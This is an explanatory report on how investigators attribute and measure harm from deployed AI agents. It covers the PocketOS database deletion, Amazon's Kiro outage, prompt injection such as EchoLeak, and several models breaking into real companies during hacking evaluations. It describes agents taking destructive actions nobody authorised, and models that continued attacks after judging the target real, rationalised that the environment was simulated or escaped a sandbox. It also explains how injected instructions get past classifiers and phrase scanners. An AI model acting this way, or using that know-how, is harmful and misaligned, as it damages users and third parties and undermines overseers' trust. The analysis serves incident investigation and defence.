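# Attributing failures and measuring damage in deployed AI agents

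## What is a deployed AI agent, and what does it mean to attribute its failure?

An AI agent is a computer system in which an AI model, running in a loop, chooses and carries out actions through software tools with limited human direction. The model is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text and generates text in reply, which is all a chatbot does. An agent can also search files, write code, use login keys and contact outside services on a user's behalf, according to *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a Live Science report on an agent that deleted a company's data. A deployed agent is one that somebody has put to real work, with permissions over real files, databases, accounts or money. Coding agents are the best-known kind, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) gives bank loan approval as an example of office work that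 organisations can also hand over to agents.

When such a system deletes a database, leaks files or enters someone else's network, the people affected want to know what caused it and how much they have lost. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls such an event an incident, meaning that the use of an agent has directly or indirectly caused harm. Finding the cause is difficult, partly because of how agents work and partly because people use "attribution" for several different questions.

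### One cycle of an agent

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, defines this type of agent as a model coupled with a harness. The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the model's input, runs the model's requests and enforces limits. The model and harness repeat a short cycle until the task ends. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) points out that without this cycle, the system answers once and stops.

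Suppose a shop runs an agent that handles customers' emails, and a customer writes to ask for a refund. The harness first assembles the context window, which is all the text the model receives when it chooses its next action. This includes the developer's standing instructions, the customer's email, descriptions of the available tools and the results of any earlier steps. The model has no other information about the case, so leaving something out can cause a failure. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to correct a bug because it does not receive all the error messages. Important instructions can also be lost in long runs if the harness compresses the text. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a harness that measures the accumulated text after each tool result and compresses it before continuing if it exceeds a threshold. An outsider can also place text in material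 the agent reads to make it follow their instructions, which security researchers call prompt injection. For example, the customer's email might tell the agent to forward the shop's customer list, and the model would receive that line in the same window as the legitimate instructions.

The model then generates a tool call, a structured request to run a command, query a database, send a message or use a service. The shop's agent might request a £40 refund on a particular order. Many models first produce a reasoning trace, text in which they work towards the action. The model may pick the wrong order, amount or tool. Ezell and colleagues sort such faults by whether the agent missed an input, misunderstood it, chose badly or executed the choice badly. They stress that these labels describe observable behaviour and do not imply a human-like mind. By chance, the same input can also lead to different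 tool calls on different runs, as Huo and colleagues explain.

A tool call is only a proposal. In Guo and colleagues' account, the harness has to check it and then run or reject it. When running a call, the harness usually attaches a stored credential, a key or token that the payment service accepts as proof of permission. This step can fail if the harness checks nothing, the tool malfunctions, or the credential gives more access than the task needs. Such broad credentials are common. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Of these, 88% require credentials and 53% rely on fixed keys or personal access tokens, while only 8.5% use OAuth, which lets a user grant an application specific permissions.

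Finally, the harness adds the result to the context window for the next cycle, so an error in one cycle can affect later ones. If the payment service's reply arrives incomplete, for example, the model may issue the refund twice. Huo and colleagues note that agents working on software issues often take more than 40 steps, and that the effect of one flawed step near the start may appear only at the end. A conventional program often halts with an error message where it breaks, but an agent can continue and deliver a wrong or unsafe result without any warning.

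### Three meanings of attribution

In one sense, attribution means identifying who acted. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) defines agent attribution as finding the operator who deployed the agent behind an observed interaction. This is difficult because two parties each hold part of the evidence. The victim sees the messages or network traffic but not the account behind them. The company that hosts the model has logs tied to accounts but does not see what the agent did in the outside world. In 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an intrusion and began reconstructing it, while OpenAI separately found anomalous activity in an evaluation it was running. According to Chocron and colleagues, the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

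Causal attribution means identifying which events or conditions produced the harm, which takes more than knowing whose agent it was. An investigator has to trace each significant action back to its origin, which might be a user's message, an entry in the agent's memory, a scheduled trigger or the model's own earlier reasoning. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent OpenClaw, classes this work as interpretation because the investigator reasons about how existing records relate and produces no new evidence.

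Responsibility means having to answer for the harm to a customer, a regulator or a court. According to guidance on the British site New Business, people are always responsible, because they decided to deploy the agent, granted its access and set up its safeguards. This doesn't settle which people are responsible, and ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports official concern that agents can make liability hard to determine by obscuring what caused an action.

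An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. A housing association rents an agent from a software supplier to practise deleting old tenant records on a test copy. A hosting company stores the records, and during a server move its staff mistakenly connect the agent's login to the live archive. Overnight the agent deletes 3,000 records that the association still needs. The association has promised its tenants in writing to keep those records safe.

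The supplier's agent acted, although the archive's log shows only the login "records-admin", which two clerks also use. The hosting company's wrong setting caused the harm, since the agent did its assigned task but on the wrong data. The association must answer to the tenants, regardless of what it later recovers from the hosting company. An investigator who identifies only the supplier's agent is right about what acted but cannot tell the association what to repair.

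### Four kinds of cause

Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) sorts the risks of agents into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced the guidance on 1 May as joint work with agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. These groups help organisations plan a deployment, but an investigator needs to identify causes after an incident. Most causes fall into four categories: attack, misconfiguration, model error and weak governance.

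*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) uses an international security standard's definition of an attack as an attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to access or use it without authorisation. An attacker may not need to break into a machine to attack an agent. For example, researchers reported a flaw called EchoLeak in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, through which an email with hidden instructions could lead the assistant to reveal confidential data without any action by the user.

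A misconfiguration is a setting or permission that differs from what its owner intended or should have set. One example is the hosting company's misdirected login in the invented case.

Model error means a harmful choice by the model that no attacker prompted and no faulty setting dictated. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list. This accomplished the user's request, but the user had not explicitly approved the method and the agent could not reverse it. In an August 2026 notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) uses the case to illustrate specification gaming, where an agent reaches the stated objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user meant. The agency adds that ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries make such actions more likely, so "model error"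 is a reasonable first label for this case but may not be the final one.

Weak governance means that an organisation lacks or ignores controls such as ownership, approval, access review and response to alerts. For example, an agent might keep full access for months after the employee who set it up has left, while its alerts go to a mailbox that nobody reads. A July 2026 notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) names several of these controls: explicit limits on what an agent may plan and execute, live monitoring, alerts, logs of actions and outcomes, and a way to halt the agent.

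Real incidents often combine these. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to its founder, Jer Crane, in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a mismatched credential. It found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the token gave access to the whole account, although Railway offered narrower access. That is a misconfiguration, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for issuing tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

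But no setting required a deletion, and nobody had asked for one. When Crane asked about it, the model generated an explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. An explanation generated after the event is weak evidence of what led to the command. The command itself is better evidence, and it fits the definition of model error. Both companies had reputations to protect, but their accounts agree on the central facts. Railway later recovered the data.

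Weak governance can occur alongside any of the other three because it belongs to a different level of explanation. An attack, a wrong setting or a bad choice by the model explains how the harm came about, while missing controls explain why nobody prevented it or stopped it in time, such as why no one reviewed the token or why a destructive command needed no approval. Accident investigators have long made this distinction. The aviation classification system that Ezell and colleagues cite puts organisational influences and unsafe supervision on separate levels from the unsafe act itself. After almost any incident, someone can name a control that would have helped, so a finding of weak governance means little unless it identifies a particular control that the organisation should have had and gives some reason to think it would have changed the outcome.

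Investigators cannot always tell the four apart cleanly. According to joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, one reason is that information flows continuously between AI and non-AI systems, which makes AI-related risks difficult to isolate from ordinary cyber threats.

### Why agents strain ordinary incident response

According to Pustozerova and colleagues, conventional security reporting assumes a clear attacker, who exploits a weakness in a system, and a clear victim, the system's operator. Responders therefore look for traces of an intruder, such as a stolen password or a malicious program, but an agent can do serious damage without leaving either.

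The agent often holds valid credentials. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's systems accepted the PocketOS deletion as they would have accepted a command from an engineer or a script, because the request came with a genuine token. *Agent Authenticator* treats this as a general failure of agent credentials, because services cannot distinguish an agent's actions from those of its human user and nothing ties an action to the person who authorised it. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want incident reports to record which identity each tool call used, and whether the agent was borrowing a user's permissions or had its own. Without that record, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the agent got around an access control or used access it had been given.

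There may be no malicious program to find. In EchoLeak, the hostile component was text in an email, and Microsoft's own software acted on it. When the cause is a model error, there is no hostile text either.

Responders cannot count on reproducing an incident. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that agents combine tools, data sources and other agents while running, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing. The model's output also varies between runs, so the same conditions may not cause harm a second time.

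The most obvious difficulty is speed. Crane said the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which left no time for anyone to review it. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues for automated monitoring that follows an agent as it works and can halt it or call in a person. It also acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly tuned monitor may overwhelm its users or miss the failures that matter. Monitoring is most worth its cost when an agent's actions are irreversible.

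An action is irreversible when nobody can restore what it changed, either because it destroyed the last usable copy or because its effect is beyond the owner's control, as with a completed payment or a sent message. Reversibility is a matter of degree and depends largely on the system that receives the command. Railway's dashboard waited 48 hours before deleting a volume, but the interface the agent used deleted it immediately, without an undo option.

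## How do investigators tell an attack from a misconfiguration, a model error or weak governance?

A database logs a deletion the same way whether a hidden instruction, a wrong setting or the model's own bad choice led to the command. Investigators therefore have to work back from the harmful action to the conditions behind it, and they need some idea of which conditions to look for. Ezell and colleagues list possible conditions for AI agents, adapted from the study of accidents.

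### A framework from accident investigation

Human factors methods treat an accident as the result of a chain of causes, from an organisation's practices down to one person's mistake. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, an aviation scheme, includes preconditions, such as environmental conditions, between unsafe supervision and the unsafe act. Ezell and colleagues also use a chain of causes, but theirs consists of system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

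System factors are features that an agent carries from one use to the next, such as its training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and harness. A fault in any of these can produce a whole class of incidents. In April 2025, for example, an update to OpenAI's model GPT-4o made it flatter its users. OpenAI suspected that the cause was a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

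Contextual factors are specific to a particular deployment. The task may be vague, conflict with other instructions or have too small a budget. A tool may be unavailable, faulty, insecure or more powerful than the task requires. Information may be missing, wrong or malicious. Prompt injection and excessive permissions are both contextual factors, but only prompt injection requires an attacker.

Cognitive errors are the missed inputs, misunderstandings, bad choices and botched actions described earlier. In Ezell and colleagues' example, an agent adding card payments to a website might overlook part of the existing code, not understand that subscriptions need recurring billing, build its own card form when a safer ready-made one exists, or leave out error handling.

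These errors come closest to the harm in the causal chain, but the framework treats them as products of the system and its context, so an investigator who finds one still has to ask what made it likely. The categories can also overlap. For example, a badly specified reward in training is part of the system, but it also encodes a goal that the task defines. Ezell and colleagues advise choosing whichever category best points to a repair.

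Each factor is only a hypothesis until some record bears on it, so the framework also matches factors to evidence.

| Factor | What it covers | Records that help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training and feedback data, learning methods, system prompt, harness | System prompt, harness logs and code, design documents, change logs |
| Contextual | Task definition, tools, information | User's prompt, web pages and other outside text, tool versions, access requirements, tool state and errors |
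| Cognitive | Observation, understanding, decision-making, execution | Reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, timestamps and identifiers |

The records in the last row are also relevant to the other factors, but they are almost the only evidence about cognitive errors. Investigators can also rerun the model if they have the same version and settings. Reasoning traces can reveal a false assumption, but they do not always reflect the process that produced the action.

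Ezell and colleagues tried the framework on EchoLeak, the Copilot email flaw. Public advisories showed that hidden instructions reached the model and that the harness did not filter them. The model may have failed to distinguish those instructions from a user's request, or it may have identified them as foreign and complied anyway. To determine which happened, investigators would need the logs, the reasoning traces and the history of Microsoft's defences.

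The framework leaves out the organisational levels of the aviation scheme. Its list of factors includes weak input filtering and unclear instructions, but not a missing approval step, an agent without an owner or an alert that nobody answers. Investigators testing for weak governance have to add those factors.

### From factors to tests

With that addition, an investigator can reduce the framework to four questions.

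*Did third-party text ask for the action?* The text must have entered the context window before the action and come from someone with no authority to instruct the agent. Text that only misled the agent doesn't count. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes a case in which, by Amazon's account, one of its engineers acted on bad advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The wiki contributed to the fault, but nobody had planted anything in it. A "no" to this question rules out only prompt injection, so responders still have to check for ordinary intrusions, such as a thief using the agent's stolen key directly.

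To check whether a permission matched its owner's documented intent, the investigator compares the setting in force at the time of the incident with a policy, ticket or design document. The document must predate the incident, because after a loss almost any owner will say they never meant to allow what happened. If no such document exists, the investigator can ask only what the owner should have set, which is much easier to dispute.

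*Would a competent agent with the same inputs have acted so?* The comparison must use the same full context window, because a choice that looks reckless in hindsight may have been reasonable given the information supplied. A model's output varies, so a single rerun is weak evidence. If the same model repeats the harmful action in 95 of 100 reruns, investigators should suspect the inputs or the training, whereas if it does so only once, the fault is probably rare. Giving the same material to other models or a skilled person helps show what a better choice would have been. Agents have no settled standard of competence, so this is the least objective of the four questions.

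*Was a feasible control absent or ignored?* Investigators can easily answer "yes", but the cases below help show why the question is hard to answer well.

### One deleted table, four times

Suppose that every Friday a bicycle shop has its agent delete all database tables labeled "temporary". The shop lets the agent's login delete any table because the agent also runs a yearly purge, and the shop's access policy records this choice. On an ordinary Friday, six tables have the label, and the agent deletes only those six.

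In the first version of the accident, the agent reads a supplier's note during the clean-up. An outsider has added a line to the note telling the agent to delete the "customers" table as well, and the agent deletes it.

In the second version, the note is clean, but a clerk has mistakenly labelled the "customers" table "temporary". The shop's data register lists that table as permanent. The agent deletes all seven tables labelled "temporary", as instructed.

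In the third version the labels are right and the note is clean. The agent deletes the six temporary tables and then deletes "customers" too.

The fourth version is the same as the third, except that the database service offers a 24-hour hold on deletions. Security reviewers told the shop in March to switch the hold on, but nobody did. In the other versions, the service offers no hold.

| Version | Third-party text asked for it? | Settings matched documented intent? | Competent agent would have done it? | Feasible control absent or ignored? | Finding |
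|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Disputable | None identified | Attack |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | None identified | Misconfiguration |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | None identified | Model error |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | Yes, the hold | Model error and weak governance |

The database log alone cannot distinguish the four cases, because it shows the same login, command and table in each. To tell them apart, investigators need the note as the agent received it, the history of the labels, the transcript and reruns, and the March review.

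The "disputable" entry reflects disagreement about whether a model that follows injected instructions has also failed. Arguably, a competent agent would read a supplier's note for information without taking orders from it. On that view the model failed too, and Ezell and colleagues would list a cognitive error beside the hostile text. But calling the event only a model error would hide the attacker, and the shop needs to know that someone is tampering with its suppliers' notes.

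### Why "the" cause may not exist

In the fourth version, the shop's owner may reasonably want to know which finding was the real cause. Lawyers and engineers often start with the but-for test, under which a condition counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Both conditions pass this test. The shop would still have its table if the agent had left "customers" alone, and if the hold had been on, staff could have cancelled the deletion the next morning, assuming someone noticed in time.

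The but-for test is known to fail in some cases. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give the example of a candidate who wins an election 11–0. Changing any single vote would not change the winner, so the test finds that no voter caused the victory. They fix this by allowing other facts to change first. If five voters switch sides, the candidate still wins 6–5, and each remaining vote for the winner becomes decisive. A vote can therefore count as a cause even when changing it alone would not have changed the winner.

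They then use the number of changes to grade causes. If *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before a factor becomes decisive, then

degree of responsibility = 1/(*k* + 1).

A factor that is not a cause scores 0. In an 11–0 vote, *k* is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, *k* is 0 and each of the winner's six supporters scores 1.

This grading helps when several conditions could each have caused the failure on their own. Suppose an outsider plants the same malicious line in two notes, the agent reads both before acting, and either would have been enough. Removing only one note would not change the outcome, so neither counts as a cause under the but-for test. Chockler and Halpern's measure assigns each note 1/2, because the outcome would depend on that note after one other change, the removal of the other note.

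It does much less when several conditions were all necessary, which is common in agent incidents. Take the fourth version of the bicycle shop and suppose, in addition, that the shop's policy allowed the login to delete only temporary tables, while the login in fact could delete anything. Let *M* be 1 if the model issues the command, *P* be 1 if the login has the power to carry it out, and *H* be 1 if no hold is on. The loss *L* is then

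*L* = *M* × *P* × *H*.

The model's choice, the wrong permission and the missing hold all equal 1, so the loss occurs. Setting any one of them to 0 prevents it without any other change, so *k* is 0 for each and each scores 1. The scores add up to 3, so they aren't shares of the fault. A fourth condition that no one would call a fault, such as the shop having scheduled a clean-up that night, would also score 1.

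Investigators can use the scores to list the places where one repair would have been enough to prevent the failure. Chockler and Halpern suggest using them to measure how well a system tolerates faults, since the outcome depends wholly on any component with a score of 1. They also warn that the choice of variables can change the scores. In their example of two children throwing rocks at a bottle, the child whose rock arrives first scores 1/2 in a simple model and can score 1 in a more detailed one.

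People still pick out one necessary condition and call it the cause. They tend to blame whatever was unusual, so nobody mentions a clean-up that happens every Friday. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, refines the definition of a cause to take account of normality, which is well known to affect such judgements. With AI agents, however, people disagree about what is normal, and a dispute at Amazon was largely about that.

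### The Kiro dispute

A system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, went down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarized by GeekWire. Four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. The agent determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee called this and another outage "small but entirely foreseeable", and said engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention.

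Amazon replied in a public post that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had enquired about it. Amazon called the interruption brief but gave no duration. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company said that Kiro by default requests authorisation before acting, but that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected". It also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

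These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon does not deny that Kiro made the change, and the newspaper's original story included Amazon's claim of user error. Amazon's post called the report of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the denial was about which part of the business had the problem.

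On the four questions, nobody has alleged that third-party text contained an instruction to delete the environment. Amazon says the permission was wrong, although it has not published the policy that would prove it. That supports "misconfiguration", but it does not support "not AI", because a broad permission deletes nothing until someone or something uses it. The outage would not have happened if Kiro had chosen a repair that left the environment in place, and the deletion would have failed if the role had been narrower. On the facts both sides seem to accept, Kiro's choice and the broad role each score 1.

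Amazon argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, which treats Kiro as an ordinary tool and the role as the abnormal factor. The newspaper's sources saw the agent's decision to delete a working environment as abnormal. Investigators would need the task and inputs Kiro received to determine whether the model erred, and neither is public. Rebuilding a faulty environment from scratch can be a sensible repair, so the choice alone does not prove that the model erred. Both accounts also have limits, since Amazon sells such tools and the newspaper's sources were anonymous.

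A later episode at Amazon is a reason to keep early drafts of an incident report. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents about a series of outages first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and that, according to CNBC, someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon maintains that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that its cause was unrelated to AI. Without the reasoning behind the edit, an outsider cannot tell whether it was an honest correction or only made the documents look better.

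### One label, three companies

Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google each broke into real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. In the summer of 2026, each company pointed to a misconfiguration in an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing firm.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in six of them, which made up three incidents. Each model had to find hidden information by breaking into a fictional target. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

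Meta's account is much shorter. In a statement that Willison reproduces from CNN, a spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving Meta's model Muse Spark internet access, and confirmed that the model had exploited a security flaw at another company. ComplexDiscovery notes that Meta has not confirmed a press report that the model also altered the victim's internal environment. Google's incidents took place in May. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Gemini cracked a password at the real company, and in two other runs it used login details it had found in public repositories.

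The label is accurate but incomplete. Nobody intended the connection to be open, and closing it would have kept all of these models from reaching their victims. In ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), an Irregular spokesperson said that the Google case had the same origin as the others. The firm also stressed that no "sandbox escape" had occurred, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). In the Hugging Face intrusion, by contrast, OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw to escape their sandbox.

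But the setting does not explain why the models behaved differently once they were connected. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 identified the target as real in its reasoning and continued the attack. Across those runs, it extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Early in the run, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but it later concluded that the environment was simulated, partly because the system date was 2026. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it concluded that the victim was real. Google says that Gemini also stopped in all three of its cases.

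The open connection alone cannot explain why some runs continued and others stopped, because all of them had it. The scenarios varied as well as the models, so, as Anthropic warns, this was not a controlled comparison. Investigators would still do well to analyze the break-in and the decision to continue separately. The misconfiguration was necessary for the break-in, but Opus 4.7 took some data after identifying its target as real, and that also required its decision to continue.

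It is harder to say whether a competent agent would have broken in. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, and such exercises often include realistic details, so treating the first real server as part of the exercise was understandable. Mythos 5's conduct is less excusable. To publish its package, the model looked for a phone number, tried to get money to pay for one, and eventually registered with a free email provider. Anthropic concedes that a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise.

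Anthropic changed its attribution within five weeks. On 30 July it called the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", alignment being the degree to which a model acts as its developers intend. On 31 August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to preserve a convenient conclusion. The other was a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. The company also acknowledged a separate case from the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access, so an accidentally open connection cannot explain that case.

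Google rejected misalignment as an explanation because Gemini had stopped. Stopping is relevant to how the model behaved after it recognised its mistake, but by then it had already entered three companies' systems. Meta has published too little for anyone to answer the competence question about Muse Spark. The shared label is therefore well supported as a finding about a setting, but what is known about each of the three models is quite different.

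Labels also stay in use after the investigations behind them end. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a 1 September entry in a public incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary that mentions the changes Anthropic made after the incidents but gives only "misconfigured test environments" as the cause. Anyone counting causes across that database would miss the two alignment issues.

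### Does "weak governance" explain anything?

Weak governance is easy to blame after an incident. Wharton's article, for instance, attributes Amazon's retail outages in March 2026 to "relying on a powerful but immature technology without proper safeguards". The same explanation could be given for almost any agent incident, and nobody could disprove it.

The table above records no missing control in the first three versions of the bicycle shop example, but a determined critic could find one. The shop could have used a separate login for the yearly purge and limited the Friday login to tables labeled "temporary". The problem is deciding whether that omission makes every version a governance failure.

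An accuser who names a missing control should also show that the organisation knew of it or should have, that it was feasible at the time, and that it would have worked. The separate login would have worked in the first and third versions, because the database would have refused to delete an unlabelled table. It would have made no difference in the second, because the clerk had mistakenly given "customers" the label. The general complaint applied equally to all three versions, whereas the specific one is false in the second, which makes it worth investigating in the others.

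Investigators need to be careful when claiming that a control would have worked if that control depends on people. Suppose that the shop had lacked an approval step, and that the only clerk available would have approved every request without reading it. Adding the step alone would have changed nothing. It becomes decisive only if the clerk also reads the requests, so *k* is 1 and the missing step scores 1/2. An investigator would need to recommend both changes.

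What the organisation should have known depends on the information available before the accident. Chockler and Halpern separate blame from responsibility for this reason. They define the degree of blame as a person's average degree of responsibility across the situations that the person thought possible beforehand, weighted by how likely each seemed. A doctor whose drug kills a patient may have a responsibility of 1 but no blame if he had no idea of the side effect. A lawyer may answer that the side effect was well documented and that he should have checked. For the bicycle shop, the March review is enough to establish what the organisation should have known. Without it, the investigator would need comparable evidence, such as the database company's own warnings or an earlier near miss.

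The AWS case partly meets this stricter test, so weak governance is a plausible but unproven finding. The named control is mandatory peer review for production access, which Amazon introduced afterwards. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* notes reports that the AI tools had operator-level permissions and that such review was not mandatory before. Amazon's adoption of the rule is good evidence that it was feasible, but does little to show that anyone was negligent in not adopting it earlier, because careful companies also add safeguards after small accidents. The remark that the outages were foreseeable comes from one anonymous employee, and no one has shown that a reviewer would have noticed the role's excessive permissions or rejected Kiro's plan.

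The case against the test environments is stronger. Anthropic names the controls: checking every route to the internet before a test begins, watching the logs as the test runs, and reviewing transcripts more thoroughly. The first meets all three requirements. Anthropic stated in the prompt that there was no internet access, so it knew that the exercise relied on isolation. Testing a connection takes little effort. The route was open, so a competent check would very probably have found it. Live monitoring would have helped only if a person or an automatic rule had stopped the run in time. In August Anthropic conceded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that it had needed several.

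## Why do attacks written in ordinary language get past conventional scanners?

Most security software is designed to recognise harmful code and known bad addresses, and an injected instruction may contain neither. The software therefore usually doesn't flag third-party text that contains such an instruction when it arrives, which makes it harder for investigators to tell whether that text called for an agent's action.

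### What conventional tools look for

Most conventional tools compare a file, message or connection with something already known to be bad. Antivirus engines look for signatures, distinctive fragments of known malicious programs. Reputation services check web addresses against lists of those that have served malware. VirusTotal, a widely used scanning service, combines about 70 antivirus engines with such lists (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026, *ClawHub Security Signals*). Static analysis searches code, without running it, for dangerous patterns, such as a script that downloads a program and immediately runs it. Vulnerability scanners compare installed software with a public catalogue of known flaws. Data-loss tools look for outgoing text shaped like a card number or access key.

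Conventional scanners can be very good at finding what they were built to find. Access keys, for example, have a recognisable format, so a pattern can catch them. Before publishing data on 67,453 add-ons for agents, Koc and colleagues ran a scanner for passwords and keys and redacted 387 suspicious values. A final check found no verified secrets left.

The supplier's note in the bicycle shop example would pass all of these checks. The added line is an instruction to delete a table, written as a plain sentence. It contains no program, web address or card number, and the shop's software may be fully up to date.

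### Why a sentence has no signature

An attacker who alters a malicious program has to keep it working, but a request can be reworded in almost any way and still work, so a scanner that looks for known phrases can miss an attack in unfamiliar words. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns for this reason against relying on lists of forbidden phrases. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes a scanner that checks tool descriptions against 47 known templates. Phrase lists can also flag text that only discusses attacks. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched web pages for a much longer list of 3,963 phrases and found 31,206 matches, of which manual review confirmed 15,387. Many of the others were tutorials, documentation or news articles about prompt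 injection.

The same sentence can also be harmless or harmful depending on who sends it and who reads it. A request for the customer list is routine when a sales manager sends it to a colleague, but it may be an attack when a stranger sends it to an agent that can open the customer database and send email. The content alone is therefore weak evidence of an attack. In Koc and colleagues' data, SkillSpector, a scanner from the chip company NVIDIA that uses a language model, warned of possible data theft in 1,196 add-ons that the marketplace finally judged clean and in 996 that it judged suspicious. Honest add-ons also move private data, for example by summarising email and posting the summary to a channel the owner chose.

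The most fundamental difficulty is that the model receives instructions and data in one stream. David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Developers can stop it by marking the form's contents as data, which the database will then never execute. Language models have no equivalent mark, since they only predict the next piece of text from all the text so far. Training and labelling can make a model less likely to follow instructions in a document, but can't guarantee that it will ignore them. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

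### Web pages, emails and shared documents

Khodayari and colleagues provide the best count of injections on the open web. They searched 1.2 billion addresses in a public archive for a list of phrases and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. This is a minimum, because the list missed unfamiliar wording. They found more through two services that scan internet-connected machines. About 70% of all the confirmed injections were in parts of a page that browsers do not display.

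Few of these injections resemble the attack on the bicycle shop. Site operators had placed 80.6% of those in the archive on their own pages. Across the whole collection, about 4,000 were meant to protect content from AI systems, 3,000 to detect automated visitors, and 1,500 to manipulate somebody's reputation. An investigator who finds such text in an agent's history has found a third-party instruction, but its author may only have wanted to keep bots away.

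The instructions also rarely worked. In 5,200 trials, 13 models had to summarise pages containing the instructions. Smaller models that received the page as plain text followed them most often, at 8%. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. The trials did not test agents with powerful tools, and a determined attacker would probably write something more persuasive than a site owner's stock phrase.

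Email lets an attacker choose the victim. The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that researchers at Aim Security built a working demonstration in January 2025. Their email had no malicious attachment and read like an ordinary business request. When an employee later asked Copilot about internal matters, it retrieved the email along with the company's own files. The model then generated an answer that caused the employee's software to send confidential details to an outside server, without the employee clicking anything.

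Microsoft used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to catch injected instructions. The company also filtered links in Copilot's answers and restricted which sites the browser could contact. The demonstrated attack got past all three defenses. It sent the data out through a Microsoft service on the approved list, so a check for bad addresses would not have flagged it.

A vulnerability scanner would not have helped customers against EchoLeak either. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published the catalogue entry in June, so customers had no outdated version to find and nothing to install. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5. Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers,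 so EchoLeak is evidence of a possible attack rather than an actual theft. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a precursor in the same product, an email-borne flaw found in February 2024 that required the user to click a link.

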